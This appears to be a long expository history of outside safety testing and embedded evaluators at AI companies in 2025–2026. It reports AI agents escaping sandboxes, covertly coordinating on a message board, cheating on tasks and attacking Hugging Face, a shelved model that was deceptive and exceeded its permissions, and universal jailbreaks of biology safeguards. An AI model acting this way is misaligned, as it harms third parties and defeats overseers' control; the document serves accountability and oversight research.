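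The work began in May, more than two months before the launch. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two met roughly once a week. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it published the system card on launch day, and it planned to give UK AISI the updated system for more testing.

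Some flaws came mainly from product configurations that could let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed those configurations and retrained some of its classifiers to deal with other attacks. UK AISI had sent more than a dozen detailed reports by the release of GPT-5 in August.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, objected that it was unclear how hard it would be to find more vulnerabilities after OpenAI fixed the ones testers had found. The criticism is fair, because the card reports the number of attacks but not the effort they took. OpenAI partly answered it in September, reporting that towards the end of testing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many moderation flags while developing it. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing the attack.

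To check that it could catch such users, OpenAI had sent two days of the red teamers' conversations to its enforcement staff, who banned every active tester. An attacker who spread the questions over several accounts would be harder to catch. OpenAI also admitted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, and that forbidden information might appear briefly while the agent was working, even if the system blocked the final answer. It opened a bug bounty to pay outside researchers for reporting flaws the testers had missed.

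### Reviewing the method for gpt-oss

Unlike ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss is a downloadable model that OpenAI could not patch after release. Before releasing it on 5 August 2025, OpenAI therefore measured how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High. They say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

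METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed this method. They received a draft of the paper and details of the training data and tests, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) says it submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI and METR must have counted differently, because that leaves only five recommendations from the other reviewers but six urgent ones still to account for. METR considered five of its urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

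Several of the requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. This test mattered more than most because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests METR considered. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated models' performance, and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, and added a new test based on procedures unavailable online.

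OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to give models several attempts in every test and keep the best one, which OpenAI expected to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from its risk thresholds because the test covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that nothing else provided the same information. The third was to account for refusals differently when comparing open and closed models, which OpenAI doubted would reveal much.

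The review improved the measurements, but it was much narrower than an independent assessment of the release. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the model. Its threat model also left out some better-funded users, such as a biology company that might retrain the model extensively and publish the result.

OpenAI partly addressed METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. It said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Although METR could help make the scores more accurate, it could not check what score would have stopped the release.

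SecureBio also tested the model itself. The maliciously trained version generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model then available for comparison, but worse than o3. OpenAI later found that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, performed about as well as the maliciously trained gpt-oss. This result supported OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open models, though OpenAI ran the later comparisons itself.

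### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

By late 2026 developers were relying on safeguards to keep the public from using model capabilities that were available to vetted scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduces two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A universal jailbreak for Fable's biology safeguards could give any customer help that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved organisations.

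Strong safeguards also interfere with harmless work. Fable 5, an earlier version, switched to a weaker model when its filters detected a risky biology question, which often affected people asking about health or studying biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85%. A change that large is a good reason to have specialists attack the safeguards again, since a filter that stops fewer harmless questions may also miss more harmful ones.

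The outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to follow because the testers published their own account. SecureBio says in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

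SecureBio tested the same checkpoint with different safeguards: a "railfree" version with no biological safeguards, one with only the trained refusals, and others with the product's full protections. The version with only trained refusals rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, which was a serious weakness. A similar version of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

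The versions with full protections had refused these requests from the start, so ordinary users would probably not have got the answers even without the fix. But one of the two main layers of protection was barely working on this task, and a tester who saw only the finished product would not have known. OpenAI fixed the problem within a week. SecureBio's perfect result afterwards came from the same test that had exposed the problem, and testing with new requests would have given stronger evidence that the refusals worked more generally.

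SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities since earlier models, but no sudden jump. Another outside group, Sequitur Research, tested how much laboratory work the model could do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and then design checks on its own results. This test covered more of the practical work than the specialists' testing of ChatGPT agent, which had mostly examined the agent's knowledge and planning.

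### Why the fixes are easier to trace

OpenAI defined what would count as a failure before the testing of ChatGPT agent began. It had sorted biological information by risk and written rubrics for dangerous answers, so it could score each submission. The people who tested DALL·E 2 for bias had no comparable standard for judging whether a set of pictures was acceptable.

Biological safeguards are also unusually easy to repair. A developer can adjust a filter or monitor without retraining the main model, and the tester can then repeat the attack. By contrast, fixing the problem Apollo warned about in Claude Opus 4 required changes to the model's training, and Anthropic launched the model before Apollo had tested those changes. OpenAI says it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It apparently failed to do this with the phishing prompt that Labenz kept resubmitting.

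The company's incentives also help. Once OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High, it needed to show that the safeguards were adequate, and blocking seven attacks was much cheaper than cancelling the product. Evidence about how much the model helps an attacker has a less direct effect. OpenAI's specialists gave mixed answers on this, and the company chose the stricter classification as a precaution.

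Most of the evidence for these repairs still comes from the developers, and the details others would need to verify that evidence could also help an attacker. OpenAI did not say how many of the 16 submissions over its threshold it had fixed and how many it had decided to allow.

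## Evaluators working inside the companies, 2026

Biosecurity specialists can check whether a fix works by attacking the product again, but outsiders can't learn from prompting a model whether its developer monitors its own AI agents properly or what staff do when an agent misbehaves. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders into their offices to study such questions. The strongest argument for this access came from an incident that began inside OpenAI and mostly involved a model the company had never released.

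### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents in separate sandboxes, environments meant to isolate a program from other systems. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a message board and worked together to cheat on their task. On 11 July, to get the answers, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

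OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 27 June, another team followed up on an automated security alert and found more evidence of the activity. On 5 July, an outage on the message board triggered a security incident. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

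*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

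OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses several factors behind the incident, including difficult tasks that left the agents no safe way out and the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself been involved in the activity under investigation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

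OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first month of warning signs. It also did not give them the internal model that had powered most of the agents. Greenblatt said the investigators' understanding of the incident changed greatly near the end, when they obtained much fuller data. Jackson and Ford accept that the limits may have had good reasons but object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they saw. The investigation was still valuable, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

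### What a test before launch would have missed

Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not released and has since deactivated, so the usual pre-launch tests would not have covered it. Even if Apollo had received a copy, an ordinary test of one model in an invented workplace would probably not have reproduced hundreds of agents sharing a message board. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, and the incident was a much clearer example than any METR had then.

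Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an outsider needs to know whether the company's monitors cover every place it uses the model, and how staff respond to an alert. At OpenAI, the response failed more obviously than the coverage, since staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the attack. Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company can help because they show what it did when nobody had set up a test.

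Pre-launch testing had given some warning, though. In June, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often, but METR could not foresee that OpenAI's agents would organise on this scale or that the company would be so slow to respond.

Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI's employees had better access than any outsider, and some saw the problem. They needed someone with the authority to stop the tests, or permission to tell people outside the company. An embedded evaluator who can see everything but cannot publish or reach the board would be in much the same position.

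### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had begun to look beyond individual models before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, resulted from an exercise with four AI companies that METR says took place in February and March. Apollo cites the report to support its argument that the controls and norms around a model matter as much as the model itself. METR was also an early user of AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

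In October METR published proposals for three kinds of company assessment. In the first, it would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. In the second, it would ask whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. In the third, it would measure how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI.

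These assessments require information that companies do not normally give testers, such as incident records and monitoring logs. The logs would have been directly relevant to OpenAI's sandboxes that summer, where agents evaded effective intervention for more than a month.

### From pledges to contracts

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. He pledged to give them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do this but said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others.

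Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker because a company can work with an evaluator without giving it the access an employee has.

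Amodei compared embedding evaluators to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The objection is sound, because a bank cannot end its supervision when it dislikes the findings. But the comparison still explains the evaluators' intended role, which is to follow a company's work over time instead of examining one product.

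On 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding about how the company handled a past incident, which readers may need before the company has fixed anything.

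Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered in addition to access.

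On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Apollo and METR, had worked with OpenAI before. The other two were Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Arrangement | Scope | Length and staff | Access | Redaction and publication |
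|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge; six staff | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | No veto; Anthropic can redact sensitive information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months; six staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
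| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitors | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | Editorial control, but redactions and no published results on internal-only models |
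| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training by examining models' internals | Continuing collaboration | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims to test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong evaluations do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended in September that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's claims. This makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that the answer doesn't matter.

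METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower but gives it more freedom within its limits. METR can examine one large run of reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded for the successful ones. It can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and can choose which searches and experiments to do first. The first phase does not cover problems in other runs.

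### METR's first results at Anthropic

The first major test of these arrangements came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed employees about 15 times. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse data.

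METR started a month before Amodei's pledge and had roughly 27 weeks of one person's work in total. It could study how much computing power Anthropic used for training, how Anthropic's unreleased models scored on benchmarks, and how the company expected future models to perform. METR called this access unprecedented.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower because it covered only well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's work.

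The main published measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the company's recent growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The conclusion that progress had accelerated is therefore better supported than the exact factor of two.

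Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's results from internal models ruled out the explanation that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Results from public models alone were consistent with that explanation. An ordinary pre-deployment test could not have ruled it out, because METR needed scores from several unreleased models over time.

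### The redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival companies speed up their work. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

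Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is serious. If METR had found that a particular method made research much faster, publishing it could help every other developer speed up too. But withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell how much of it would have been dangerous to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator would examine.

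The redactions don't appear to have made the assessment more flattering. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the full case for rapid acceleration was stronger than the published one. He also says Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

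Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for permitting the investigation and accepts the redactions if it could not have happened without them. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A legislature could examine the evidence in private without giving it to competitors, and the check would depend less on Anthropic's consent.

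### What Anthropic had told the public

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had published in August. Outsiders had rarely been able to make such a comparison. In the public version's section on AI that automates research, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

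The public wording was probably accurate as Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was and how uncertain the company felt. This mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

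Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy. She thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Given the timing, METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic also had its own data and could have reached the decision without METR.

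### How close to an employee?

Critics of the OpenAI agreements objected most strongly to the gap between Altman's promise and the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part and to receive any additional access they request during the six weeks. Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

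Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

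Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning may not come forward if the company has to know about the conversation first. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack might have faced this problem.

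Apollo also cannot freely publish what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI formally confirmed it, or if Apollo found independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These restrictions protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but give it considerable control over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's employees remember.

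Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises the right to explain such limits publicly, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". The right is useful because it lets Apollo report the gaps in its work itself, whereas readers of the *GPT-4 System Card* learned that ARC had not tested the final model only because OpenAI chose to tell them. But Apollo cannot fill those gaps. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a conclusion about the models or their safeguards.

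Transluce faces the most damaging restriction on publication. It may study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about internal-only models. The model behind 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident was internal-only, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public if it had found the same tendency in that model. Its complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

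Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is an improvement, since Nathan Labenz had no such right when he tested GPT-4.

### The minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out what they wanted before either company announced its terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, has signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. They asked for five things:

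- evaluators who are independent of the company and control their own reports
- several evaluators with different expertise, who can disclose their disagreements
- public methods, findings and terms, and direct communication with the board
- protection from retaliation, including secure funding
- the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff

The signatories accepted redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, but wanted a time-limited process. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions probably fits the intellectual property exception. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models fits none of the exceptions as it stands, because it applies even to findings that reveal nothing sensitive.

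OpenAI did better on variety, with four assessors examining different parts of its work. Goodfire's role is the hardest to reconcile with the letter's demand for independence, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

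Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, signed the letter and two months later announced a pilot with much less access than the letter demanded. This was a reasonable compromise for a first project, since refusing would have left the public with no assessment from Transluce. But it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when they need the company's permission to begin. Transluce hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

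Mowshowitz is also pleased that OpenAI is voluntarily running the pilots, with capable partners and on important questions, but insists that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. He says former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Their objection deserves weight because they know what an employee can see. An outsider may be impressed by access to training checkpoints without realising how much of a company's knowledge is in its internal messages.

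OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said it was granting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Anthropic has argued that some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Both companies have good reasons to screen people and keep sensitive material on their own computers, but those reasons do not explain why the company should have to be involved before an employee can confide in an assessor.

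### A design for permanent evaluators

Researchers at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, had published proposals for addressing many of these problems in September. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that embedding can make access safer as well as deeper, because evaluators can work under a developer's own security controls. This partly answers the companies' worry about leaks, since a company takes less risk by letting an evaluator read a document on a company laptop in the company's office than by sending the document elsewhere.

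Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to them, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots clearly cover alignment and monitoring. None of the four announced assignments focuses on security controls and permissions, although agents escaping their sandboxes was the central failure in the Hugging Face incident.

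The proposal also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot can establish whether a set of tests is any good, but the company may change its models and monitors soon afterwards. Apollo's four months are better, and Anthropic's promise of ongoing access is closest to the proposal. Continuous access also makes it harder for a company to prepare for evaluators, because they don't come for a separate visit.

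Finally, they recommend clear escalation procedures, so that evaluators know whom to tell when they find something serious. Transluce's agreement has such a procedure, but it ends with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident wanted stronger measures. Cotra, who took part in the investigation, said the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering to share data or bring in investigators.

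### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October before any of the four pilots had been announced, apparently because of its own tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

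The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch when a company takes the results seriously. It came only a month after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, when releasing a model that exceeded its permissions would have been unusually hard to defend. No outside assessor has published an account of the tests, so the public cannot tell how bad the results were or whether earlier models would have met the same standards.

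OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that did not settle whether the model was safe to keep using inside the company. METR and Apollo want embedded evaluators partly to answer that question. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the day after it announced the pilots and about two weeks before Transluce's staff were due to start work.

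## Independence, pay and the right to publish

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic see far more than the GPT-4 testers did, but they still depend on the companies they assess. A company can choose its testers, pay them, and decide whether they test its next model and what they may publish. Critics tend to call all of this a conflict of interest, but the evidence differs for each part. Control over publication has clearly changed what the public can read. The best evidence that choosing and paying an assessor distorts the findings comes from factories in India. Researchers say the wish to keep access affects their work, but there is little proof that anyone has softened a report on an unreleased model.

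### Choosing and paying the assessor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the outside auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared this system with an alternative in a randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). According to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*, the trial covered 473 plants, 233 of them under the new system. These 233 plants were assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

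Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported much more accurately under the new system, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the money or the repeat measurements mattered most. Bias is probably harder to detect in AI testing than in pollution audits, because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is scheming, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's smoke again.

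The AI cases in this history are much weaker evidence. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which shows that a hired tester can still report unfavorable results. But a tester who had toned down a finding to please a client would be unlikely to admit it. The choice of testers can also affect results even when no one is lenient, as OpenAI acknowledged about its GPT-4 testers, who were mostly Western.

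### Keeping access

OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results prevents the most obvious kind of influence. Brundage and colleagues support such a rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. Losing access could harm a specialist in unreleased models more than losing a fee would.

Brundage and colleagues say assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that would jeopardise their access, but they don't name a report that changed because of it. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who are well placed to know about such pressure. OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 red team for discussing the model with outsiders, not for his findings.

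Researchers who test models after release don't need an invitation, but they do need an account, which the company can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies' terms of service prohibit research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

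They say this makes researchers cautious. Some wait to see what others get away with. Some study milder problems, such as attacks that produce text, when attacks that produce disturbing images may matter more. Others share their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps them get into its access programmes.

The paper bases these observations on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They are good evidence that researchers worry about losing access, but they cannot show how many have changed their work because of that worry.

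Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who research its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, the company could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or set up a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts.

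In 2022, the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines that research as work on security flaws, so it would not obviously protect someone testing a chatbot for racial bias. It also does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

A safe harbour would let more people test a model without the developer choosing them or approving their reports. But Longpre and colleagues designed theirs for public models, so it would not help anyone find problems before launch. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still recommended safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice.

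### Permission to publish

Outsiders who test a model before launch usually sign a confidentiality agreement. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the work the tester produces and the terms of the contract. A tester may use the work for non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing it.

The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots" that are not public when the tester wants to publish. If a tester finds a serious flaw in an early checkpoint and OpenAI then releases a later one, the tester would still need permission to describe the flaw. Testers have often worked with early checkpoints, so the rule could restrict a large share of their findings.

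Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about the public version of a model without approval, and ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, however, few people may still be using the model.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it points to reports it has approved by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. But the published clauses do not limit OpenAI to those grounds for refusing publication. Apollo's 2026 agreement is better because OpenAI cannot ask for a finding to be redacted merely for being unfavourable.

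There are good reasons for some secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a new jailbreak can help people misuse a model. Companies will also be reluctant to share commercial secrets with an evaluator that has leaked them before. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain METR staff may see.

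Anthropic's redactions to METR's study and OpenAI's limits on Transluce both leave the public knowing less than the evaluators do. Neither case shows that a company changed an evaluator's conclusion.

A tester can also have considerable technical independence and still publish very little. In 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini with encrypted questions on Google's hardware. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the questions, AVERI could not copy the model, and only AVERI could read and grade the answers. This prevented Google from preparing for the test. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence, and the public did not get a safety score.

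### Ways of paying

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organisation accepts no compensation for its assessments but does accept free access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Donations pay for its other costs. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that the tokens METR receives would be worth millions of dollars. Gyges is right that the tokens have value, but METR cannot pay salaries with them and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Refusing fees therefore makes METR less dependent on AI companies, though not fully independent.

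The main ways of paying for outside testing each have a different weakness.

| Source of support | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fees | Most GPT-4 testers interviewed, at about $100 an hour | People can take part without working for free | The company decides who gets the work |
| Commercial contracts | Apollo's work for Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Can support permanent specialist staff | An evaluator may rely on a few large clients |
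| Free access and credits | METR's tokens | Makes large experiments affordable | The company can withdraw them, and they don't cover wages |
| Donations | METR's running costs | The evaluator does not need the company's fees | Donors may have interests in AI companies |
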